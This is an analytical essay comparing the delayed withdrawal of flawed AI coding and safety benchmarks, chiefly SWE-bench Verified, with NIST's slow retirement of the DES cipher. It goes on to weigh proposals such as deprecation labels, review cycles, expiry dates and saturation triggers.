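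The second notice doesn't fit, because OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model the day after it published the retraction. A developer wants a respected public score most when it is launching a model, yet OpenAI gave this one up. (One might suspect that the new model had done badly on the test, but Scale AI's later repairs confirmed that many of the tasks were faulty.)

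A maintainer has less reason to wait for a successor before withdrawing a benchmark than before withdrawing a cipher. In 1999, single DES still forced an attacker to build or borrow an expensive machine, so it was better than no encryption. A misleading benchmark score can be worse than no score, because people act on it. Still, a developer that needs evidence about whether a model is dangerous may keep using a poor test if it has nothing better.

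### More users, longer lag

Among the AI cases, the more widely used tests did have longer lags. SWE-bench Verified became a standard item in model releases, and its maintainer took 16 months to warn users. SWE-bench Pro was newer, and Scale AI took eight months to do so. AISI's ranges have no outside users, and AISI reported their defeat without delay.

These cases come from only three organisations, which differ in many ways besides how many people use their tests. The delays also occur at a different stage. NIST warned users about DES within six months and then took years to remove its approval, whereas the AI delays all come before the first warning. A warning costs users almost nothing until they act on it, so the cost of replacing equipment, which explains the DES delay, is a poor explanation for OpenAI's 16 months.

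The largest relevant dataset comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 benchmarks to see whether popular ones were more saturated. More heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but mostly because they were older. After the study controlled for age, saturation had a correlation of 0.22 with citations, which was not statistically significant, and only 0.05 with the number of developers' reports that used the benchmark.

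This is weak evidence against the prediction, for two reasons. The study measured how saturated each benchmark was, and a popular benchmark could keep its endorsement longer than others even if it saturated no faster. The study also left out most obscure benchmarks. The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer documents but, of these, considered only the ones that appeared in at least five reports. A study that compares popular benchmarks with slightly less popular ones will probably miss an effect of popularity.

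### Demonstrations and calculations

NIST still considered DES adequate after Wiener published a costed design for a key-finding machine, but it issued its warning within six months of EFF's working machine. (A review was already due, so the machine may not deserve all the credit.)

AISI's conduct fits the prediction best. When a model completed one of AISI's ranges, the institute published the result and explained what that result meant for the test.

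Outsiders had been publishing evidence of faults in SWE-bench Verified since October 2024, but OpenAI did not withdraw its support. OpenAI's account of the contamination begins with its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning on one of them drew on prior knowledge of the software's release notes. This evidence was a demonstration rather than a calculation, but it wasn't public, and the engineers' reviews that supported OpenAI's notice weren't cheap.

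SWE-bench Pro is a harder case for the prediction. The cheap forum audit came out the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, but OpenAI kept the recommendation for more than four months. OpenAI mentioned no outside audits when it explained its retraction, so we can't tell whether they prompted it to examine the benchmark.

NIST may have acted on EFF's result as much because it was easy to check as because it was cheap. An audit of 100 coding tasks contains 100 separate judgments, and a careful maintainer would want to repeat at least some of them before withdrawing a benchmark. If ease of checking did matter to NIST, outsiders who want a maintainer to act should publish a few faults that anyone can confirm quickly, even if a long list would be more impressive.

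### Use after withdrawal

The fifth prediction has the most support. NIST's own AI centre, then called CAISI, scored four models on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, two months after OpenAI had asked developers to stop using it. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers one Chinese and three American models on nine benchmarks, and describes only two of the benchmarks as held-out and uncontaminated. A note on the SWE-bench Verified results explains why the centre's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', but doesn't mention OpenAI's audit.

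The consequences are visible in the centre's own results. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished coding test that the centre built, it scored 44%, 34 points behind. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might a harder test of a different skill, since PortBench asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language. Either way, a reader who saw only the SWE-bench Verified scores would have thought the two models much closer than they were on PortBench.

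Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, kept running the benchmark for longer. Its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results up to 1 September, more than six months after OpenAI's notice, including results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models, citing saturation rather than faulty tests or contamination. The top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so four problems out of 500 separated first place from third. Vals AI apparently stopped when the test no longer produced a ranking, although OpenAI had given reasons months earlier to doubt what the ranking meant.

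This was the easiest prediction to get right. Many people used SWE-bench Verified, so they were unlikely to all stop in the spring of 2026. NIST's transition plan let federal agencies use DES for two years after its withdrawal, and private users continued for longer. It is unknown whether people will keep using SWE-bench Verified for nearly as long, but Vals AI's decision suggests they won't.

### The price of switching

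Some of these similarities may be coincidences, because the causes of the DES delay only partly apply to AI. The clearest difference is the cost of switching.

If a model used a generous 500,000 output tokens on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the whole run would cost $870 at the price CAISI quotes for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens. That is roughly the cost of upgrading one cash machine from DES to Triple DES, and the United States had 200,000 of them. Running the most expensive models would cost several times more, but still very little for the companies that test them. San Joaquin and colleagues also point out that developers don't need to train a model on a benchmark before they use it, so they can apply a new one immediately to the models they already have.

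The staff time may cost more than the computing. Cognition's researchers read hundreds of records of their model's attempts at SWE-bench Pro, compared them with Scale AI's records and fixed subtle faults in their set-up. This work is easier with an old benchmark because evaluators can check their set-up against a published score. CAISI, for example, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result before trusting the rest of its evaluation.

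Old scores also lose much of their value when everyone moves to a new test. A developer that has reported SWE-bench Verified scores for two years can show improvement over that time, but on a new benchmark it would start with a single score. It can run its older models on the new benchmark, but outsiders can't if the developer has shut those models down.

This is a real drawback, but it is easy to exaggerate, because the old scores were often not comparable in the first place. When Epoch AI upgraded its system for running SWE-bench Verified, scores rose significantly although the benchmark had not changed, so new results could not be compared with old ones. Epoch AI re-evaluated the key models, and its chart now leaves out the earlier results by default.

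There is also a statistical way to keep the comparison while changing the tests. CAISI borrows it from school examinations, where different pupils may sit different papers. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Since all the tasks are on one scale, an evaluator can drop a benchmark, add another and still compare new models with old ones, if enough models have taken both. CAISI combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models this way. On its scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task would be about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)).

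The method assumes that a model solves tasks through one general ability. If the model has memorised some of the answers, its estimated ability will be too high, and adding more benchmarks reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The method makes a bad test easier to remove, but doesn't correct the estimate if the test is kept.

CAISI has replaced benchmarks readily. Its newer evaluation keeps four of the eight benchmarks in the table from NIST's earlier evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and adds five. It gives no reason for dropping the other four, which include Cybench. CAISI could presumably have replaced SWE-bench Verified too, so it must have kept that benchmark for some reason other than cost.

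### What a flattering score is worth

Unlike NIST, which did not compete with anyone on the strength of DES, AI developers compete on benchmark scores and choose which ones to publish. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that a developer has little reason to abandon a test on which its model leads. Changing benchmarks can also undermine the developer's earlier claims and complicate its publicity. The benchmark's creators also have reasons to defend it, including their reputations and the software they have built around it.

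The argument is plausible, but San Joaquin and colleagues support it with examples and other papers instead of measurements. CAISI provides something closer to a measurement. DeepSeek's new model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about as good as one released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI is an American government body with an interest in showing that American models lead, so it matters that it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek may have chosen its benchmarks for innocent reasons, but they made its model look six months less far behind, which is a strong incentive to keep using favorable tests.

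This incentive isn't decisive, since OpenAI gave up two public benchmarks in five months, including one it had created. Dropping a test can also benefit a developer, because it no longer has to publish an unflattering comparison. Commercial incentives should therefore lead developers to disagree about when to retire a benchmark rather than all hold on to it. They did disagree over SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic continued to report.

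Banks wanted to keep DES because replacing it was expensive, and they would have gladly accepted a stronger cipher for free. By contrast, an AI developer with a high score on a weak test may not want a better test even if it costs nothing.

### Tests with no keeper, or with two

NIST had to review DES on a schedule, which delayed its decisions but also forced it to make them. Most AI benchmarks have no review date, and San Joaquin and colleagues point out that some have been abandoned, so nobody is left to issue a notice. Although DES stayed approved for a long time, its record is still too optimistic a guide to what will happen to these tests.

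SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem. OpenAI published it, but the academic team behind the original SWE-bench runs the official leaderboard. On 19 February 2026, four days before OpenAI's notice, Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the team had just run a full set of current models, which it does infrequently. The team's website, which carries news from May 2026, still lists Verified alongside its other tests. A developer could therefore cite the academic team as official support for the benchmark, or cite OpenAI as a reason to drop it. With DES, only the Commerce Department could say whether the standard was approved.

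### What benchmark developers and users report

Two interview studies help explain why so few people look after these tests. Li and colleagues' study is more relevant because all five participants, four of whom worked in industry, had built or maintained safety benchmarks. The researchers found them through their own contacts and social media, and spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026.

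The participants often did not know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. One had posted a benchmark on a popular sharing site and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. This person had planned to maintain the benchmark but lost the incentive because there was so little feedback. One of the five participants regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

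The participants from industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They described internal systems that combine deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave with records of real use and user feedback. Their companies change these systems constantly because people there need the results. One participant suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign.

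Li and colleagues designed their questions on maintenance to cover shifts over time in what a concept such as "harm" means, and deliberately left out contamination. The finding that four of five participants never update their benchmarks therefore doesn't directly measure how developers respond to leaked questions. But the participants raised leaks and saturation anyway, as more immediate worries, and most of them still did no maintenance. The sample was only five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, so it shows that neglect happens and some reasons for it, but not how common it is.

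Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. The interviews took place in September 2024. Almost all the participants were men, and the sample again came partly from personal contacts.

All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but researchers trusted the results much more than people in product and policy work did. In research, a higher score could be enough for a paper, and one participant said a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't be published. People in product and policy usually wanted other evidence before making a serious decision. A software developer reported never having seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. A colleague in the field had heard people argue that a score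 made a model "launchable", and found this worrying.

A sharp drop in scores could lead a team to look for a mistake or even end a project, while a high score rarely settled anything. Using a test as a filter in this way is sensible, but it makes some kinds of defeat more harmful than others. Leaked questions raise scores, so a filter that relies on low scores lets through models it should have stopped, even if nobody trusts the high scores.

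### How far to trust the comparison

This comparison includes DES and the other slow cryptographic cases because they are famous, so they can't show how long a typical broken standard keeps its approval. The AI cases have the same bias, because SWE-bench Verified left a clear public record mainly by failing conspicuously. Selecting cases this way misses events like CAISI's quiet removal of Cybench and three other tests. The study by Akhtar and colleagues is less prone to this bias because it chose benchmarks for their use and citations rather than for how they failed. But it required recent scores, so it would have missed benchmarks that people dropped promptly.

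The 82-month delay in withdrawing DES is no reason to expect an AI test to keep its endorsement that long, in a field where the best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. The DES record is more useful for showing how withdrawal can be delayed even after experts know that a standard is weak.

Another fair objection is that a cipher fails more sharply than a test, since EFF either had the key or did not. By contrast, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, looked at agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and adjusted for disagreement among maintainers. On that estimate, a score of 60% means that about 30% of the problems ended with a fix the project would accept. METR cautions that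 the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise a rejected fix.

This result does not give a maintainer a clear reason to withdraw the test, because the benchmark still ranks models correctly if the share of acceptable fixes is about the same for every model. Saturation is no clearer a reason. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the top three models on each benchmark instead of the top five, fewer than half of the benchmarks kept the same saturation label.

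The objection is right about the evidence, but it overstates how obvious a maintainer's next step is once a cipher is broken. In February 1999, NIST still thought the attack might not threaten information that needs protection only briefly, and five years of legacy use followed. Everyone agreed that DES had been broken, but they disagreed about what to do with it. With AI tests, people can also disagree about whether the test is broken. This would help explain why the first warning about SWE-bench Verified took longer than NIST's about DES, even though the test was much cheaper to replace.

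The most serious objection is that people may ignore a test long before anyone withdraws it. If so, an endorsement that lasts too long does little harm, just as it hardly matters whether NIST has withdrawn a cipher that nobody uses. The interviews support this for many published safety benchmarks, which may have no users at all.

People ignore a test much less often when its scores inform decisions. OpenAI uses such scores in its release decisions, and CAISI used SWE-bench Verified to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Hardy and colleagues interviewed people in 2024, before most of today's official testing existed, so their participants could not have described how governments now use scores.

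A company with internal tests can also ignore a failed public benchmark more safely than a customer or journalist, who may have nothing else to go on. But the company can still end up relying on an internal test that has been defeated, and only the company is in a position to find out.

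## What would shorten the delay without withdrawing tests too early?

A maintainer could shorten the delay with little effort by restricting a test one use at a time and setting a date when its approval expires unless renewed. NIST now does something like this with ciphers, with mixed results. There are detailed proposals for AI tests, but very little evidence on how well they work, because hardly anyone has tried them. A rule based on scores might have triggered a restriction on SWE-bench Verified six months before OpenAI's notice, but with one reasonable change to the formula, it would never have triggered one.

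### What haste would cost

AI tests have stayed endorsed for months after being broken, compared with years for DES, so a rule that withdraws tests too early could do more harm than the delay does.

One drawback of replacing a test is that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, but this is becoming less serious. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into one scale covering 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Those benchmarks include both the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a maths test. A retired test can stay in an index like this and still help to place older models on the scale.

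Having no test can be worse than having a flawed one. In a discussion that Epoch AI published about whether benchmarks are doomed, one speaker asked critics of flawed benchmarks to consider "how unhappy you'd be if you had nothing at all". The same speaker expected any shortage of unsaturated benchmarks to correct itself, because the only team that had one would own something very valuable. Whether a flawed test is better than none depends partly on whether people know which way it errs. A hacking range that every model completes still shows a minimum level of ability, but a coding test with leaked answers and unfair grading could overstate or understate ability.

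An easy test is still useful for catching regressions, which are abilities a model loses when its developer updates it. If a model's score drops from 95% to 80%, something has gone wrong. An easy test can also measure progress in weaker models. On Hacker News, ofirpress, a co-creator of SWE-bench, agreed that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at 93.9% but said that anyone below that score still had room to grow. Another user replied that OpenAI's complaint had not been about saturation. That is correct, and broken tasks make low scores hard to interpret too.

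### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues offer the most complete proposal. They list seven reasons to retire a benchmark. Three are saturation, contamination and a high rate of wrong answers in the marking key. The other four are:

- Statistical bias. If nearly every case in a fault-detection test is normal, a model can score well by calling everything normal.
- Task obsolescence. Nobody needs the task any more, or models have solved it. One older benchmark gives unscrambling letters the same weight as reasoning about causes.
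- Invalidated assumptions. A popular test asks a model to find one fact in a long text, but real users often need it to find several and reason about them.
- Semantic drift. Words and social conventions change, while the benchmark's labels stay as they were.

The procedure has three stages. The first is assessment, in which the maintainer regularly checks the benchmark against these reasons, reads new criticism and asks users for their views. The maintainer then chooses between partial deprecation, which repairs or removes the bad parts, and full deprecation. It can often repair leaked questions and statistical bias, but usually not an obsolete task.

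The second stage is a public report that gives the evidence, the version affected, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to read old scores. It also lists who may keep using the benchmark, such as researchers who study benchmarks themselves. In the third stage, notification, the maintainer posts the notice wherever it first published the benchmark, marks it clearly in catalogues, and writes directly to users whose important results may no longer hold.

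A government body or industry group can do all this if the maintainer won't, or no longer exists. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that runs out of money and stops answering letters about its chemistry benchmark. A safety institute waits a fixed period, then adds the benchmark to its own deprecation list. In another of their scenarios, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent, and the group appeals and wins a place for a repaired version. Every appeal should have a contact person and a timetable, and independent experts should sit on a review board.

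They propose that the EU's AI Office keep such lists for tests of dangerous capabilities. After each notice, companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline the office sets. The proposal relies partly on the Commission's power under Article 51 of the AI Act to supplement benchmarks, but that power does not obviously extend to removing them. An advisory list would be much easier to start.

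There is no sign that anyone has adopted the framework, so there is no evidence that it works. It does address a real cause of delay, the lack of anyone responsible for many benchmarks. But consultation and appeals also take time, and a company whose model leads on a test would have a strong reason to appeal its withdrawal.

Another difficulty is that a replacement may not last long. In the paper's sample report, an invented institution announces in May 2025 that it will deprecate the faulty parts of the original SWE-bench from November, and sends users to SWE-bench Verified. A user who followed that timetable exactly would have been on the replacement for about three months when OpenAI disowned it in February 2026.

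### Four labels, with dates

In 1999 NIST restricted single DES to "legacy systems" without defining them. It now has defined labels, which Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, set out for federal agencies:

- Acceptable: agencies may use the algorithm as NIST's guidance describes.
- Deprecated: agencies may still use it, but there is some risk, and the owner of the data must decide whether to take it.
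- Disallowed: agencies may no longer use it for the stated purpose.
- Legacy use: agencies may use it only on data it already protects, for instance to decrypt old files, and should trust the result no more than unprotected data.

NIST uses "deprecated" in a weaker sense than San Joaquin and colleagues, whose framework uses it to mean that people should stop using a benchmark on current and future models. Anyone who draws on both sources for AI testing will need to choose one definition.

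Each label applies to a particular use of an algorithm. For example, agencies may use Triple DES to decrypt data but not to encrypt it. Many labels also have a date. SHA-1 is deprecated through 2030 and disallowed for protecting new data after that. According to Roginsky and Vassilev (2015), NIST first announced plans of this kind in 2005, the year it withdrew DES.

NIST's deadlines have a mixed record. It kept to its end date for Triple DES but missed its 2010 deadline for SHA-1 signatures. From 2005 it expected users to move to a higher minimum strength by 2031. In the 2024 draft, however, Barker and Roginsky proposed only to deprecate the lower strength for signatures and key exchange at that point, so that agencies could move once, straight to quantum-resistant algorithms. That is sensible, but it means a vendor who expected the deadline to slip was partly right.

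Announcing withdrawal dates in advance mainly helps people who have equipment to replace, and most AI evaluators don't. Labels that restrict a test for some uses but not others would help them more.

### A review that starts by itself

NIST also has a standing board that reviews its cryptographic publications. *Background and Approach* sets a goal of reviewing each one at least every five years, or sooner if problems arise. The board asks for comments, NIST studies the document, the board proposes a decision and asks for comments again, and NIST decides. *Publication Decision Options* lists choices ranging from leaving the document unchanged to withdrawing it on a date announced in advance. NIST can skip this process and withdraw a document immediately, for example if it finds technical errors that harm users. Withdrawn documents stay online with a cover page that states their status.

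NIST's *Completed Reviews* lists 22 publications reviewed since 2021. NIST left only one unchanged and withdrew six, with each withdrawal coming between 4 and 16 months after it first asked for comments. The new process at least doesn't lead to automatic renewal, whereas the government renewed DES at each of its first four reviews.

NIST's review process is weaker evidence on speed. The six withdrawn documents were guidance on subjects such as digital signatures. None specified a widely used cipher, so the process has not yet been tested on a case like DES. NIST has also been slow to start reviewing some documents. It asked for comments on AES in May 2021, more than 19 years after approving it, and one withdrawn guide dated from January 1998. Carrying out a decision can also take years. NIST decided in March 2023 to revise the standard that contains SHA-1, but three years later the revision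 was still only a plan.

A review cycle ensures that somebody asks whether a standard still works. A five-year cycle is far too long for AI tests, since OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified 18 months after it was published.

### Successors ready in advance, and parts that swap

NIST began work on AES only 18 months before EFF broke DES. It started preparing for quantum computers much further in advance, and Barker and Roginsky report that it finished the first quantum-resistant standards while large quantum computers were still a future threat.

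Having a successor ready doesn't make people use it. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, count 23 years from the approval of AES to the end of Triple DES. They blame this partly on designers who chose an algorithm without planning for its replacement. Their remedy is crypto agility, which means building systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm without disrupting everything else. For instance, if a program encrypts files through a shared software library, engineers can change the cipher in the library and leave the program mostly alone. If a device can only handle keys of one length, its owner has to replace the device to use a cipher that needs a different length.

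Swapping algorithms can be difficult even in a well-designed system. One of the new quantum-resistant signatures takes up 2,420 bytes, about six times as much as an older signature of similar strength against ordinary computers, so it could strain a network built for the old size. The evidence for agility also comes mostly from past transitions that went slowly without it, so it doesn't show how much time agility saves.

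AI evaluators can already switch tests easily, but rules and contracts also need wording that allows a test to be replaced. If a purchasing rule names SWE-bench Verified, someone has to amend the rule when the benchmark fails. If the rule instead requires a test from a list that a named body keeps current, that body only has to update the list. This moves some of the problem to the body, which would need to be prompt and independent.

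### Expiry dates and triggers

The best explanation for the 57 months in which nothing happened to DES is that its approval continued by default. An expiry date addresses this cause by ending an approval unless someone renews it. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed already estimates such a date for each dataset, but this is an individual habit and nobody has measured its effect.

Any standard lifespan would be too long for some tests and too short for others, since many of the newer benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were already saturated and many of the older ones were not. A short term with easy renewal seems better than a long one, because renewing a good test takes a maintainer an afternoon, while a bad test with four years left can mislead people for that whole time.

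A trigger would change a benchmark's status when a measurement reaches a set level, instead of on a set date. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to write rules at the design stage for revising or retiring a test once the best models become statistically indistinguishable. Their saturation index could serve as the measurement, with the benchmark restricted at 0.7, where "high" saturation begins. Agreeing on the trigger in advance would limit the maintainer's freedom to pick whichever definition of defeat suits it, and make it harder for a developer to keep a test in use because it leads on it.

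No maintainer is known to have committed to such a rule. A saturation trigger would miss leaked questions and wrong answers, and it could go off too early for a test like LiveBench, where the top scores are close together but well short of full marks. A trigger therefore seems better suited to starting a review or adding a warning than to withdrawing a test.

### Fresh questions, version numbers and a named maintainer

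Hiding or refreshing questions is meant to make a test last longer, but it doesn't make anyone respond sooner once the test is beaten. NIST's AITE programme relies on secrecy, and Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from it against saturation, though their sample of private tests was tiny. They are more hopeful about benchmarks that keep changing, such as Dynabench, which collects new questions designed to make current models fail. But they base this on a few examples, and LiveBench's scores are bunched together despite its regular updates.

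Hidden questions can even lengthen the delay, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. For example, FrontierMath's problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of the current 338. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Some of the errors had probably been there for more than a year.

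Epoch AI acted quickly once it had found the errors. It posted the warning on 11 May and released a corrected version 32 days later, on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. The earlier problems remain available, and Epoch AI labels their results as old, as in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so Epoch AI is not entirely independent, but it still announced an embarrassing error rate.

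This is the best evidence that a named maintainer and clear version numbers help, though it is a single case involving an unusually diligent organisation. A maintainer can issue the notice, but DES had a maintainer too, so having one is not enough. Version numbers address the fear of losing old results, and they prevent the confusion that followed when two repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro appeared at about the same time. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version shown next to the benchmark's name wherever anyone cites it, but a version number doesn't show a change of status. A reader who saw "FIPS 46-3" could tell that it was newer than FIPS 46-2, but not that NIST had barred single DES from new systems.

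### SWE-bench Verified with NIST's labels

Suppose SWE-bench Verified had carried NIST's labels from the start. It would be labeled deprecated if an outside review found serious faults, and disallowed for comparing the strongest models if its saturation index reached 0.7.

| Label | Meaning for this benchmark | What happened | Under the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Any use | August 2024 | August 2024 |
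| Deprecated | Usable, with the known faults stated | No such step by OpenAI | Summer 2025, after Brand and Denain's review |
| Disallowed for the strongest models | No new scores at model launches | 23 February 2026, as advice from OpenAI | Possibly August 2025 |
| Legacy use | Reading scores already published | No such step by OpenAI | Possibly August 2025 |

The first rule depends on what counts as serious. Brand and Denain reported faults but still thought well of the benchmark. If their review is enough, the warning would have come about eight months before OpenAI's. If *SWE-Bench+* also counts, the warning would have come in October 2024.

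The second rule's restriction would probably have taken effect in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's notice. The best score that month was 74.9%. With 500 problems, the saturation index reaches 0.7 if the fifth-best model is within about eight points of the best, at roughly 67% or higher. The August date is an estimate because OpenAI's notice includes only the best score, but eight points is a wide enough margin that the fifth-best model likely fell within it.

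That result depends on the square root in the formula, which treats 500 problems as if they were about 22. If the rule used all 500, the top five models would have to be within about 1.7 points of each other at that level. Even on Vals AI's final list in September 2026, where less than a point separated the top three, the index would be no higher than 0.61. With this more conventional count, the trigger would still not have acted a year later. A maintainer would have to set the formula before the results came in, because otherwise it could choose the answer afterwards.

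An August restriction would also have had drawbacks. Over the next six months the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 problems. By ordinary statistics that is about 2.3 standard errors, so the gain was probably not just luck, although some of it may have come from memorisation. Developers would have lost this information when they had little to replace it. SWE-bench Pro came out the same year, so in August it was either brand new or not yet available, and it turned out to have serious faults of its own. OpenAI also used coding scores to track dangerous capabilities and would have had to rely on private tests sooner.

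The deprecated label would have done much less harm. Developers could have kept reporting scores as long as they stated the faults, and the saturation trigger could have prompted an audit instead of a ban. OpenAI's own audit began similarly, when the company noticed that progress had slowed. If the trigger had prompted an audit in August, OpenAI might have found the 82 faulty problems several months earlier. CAISI could still have run the benchmark on DeepSeek's model in April 2026, but it would have had to tell readers about the audit.
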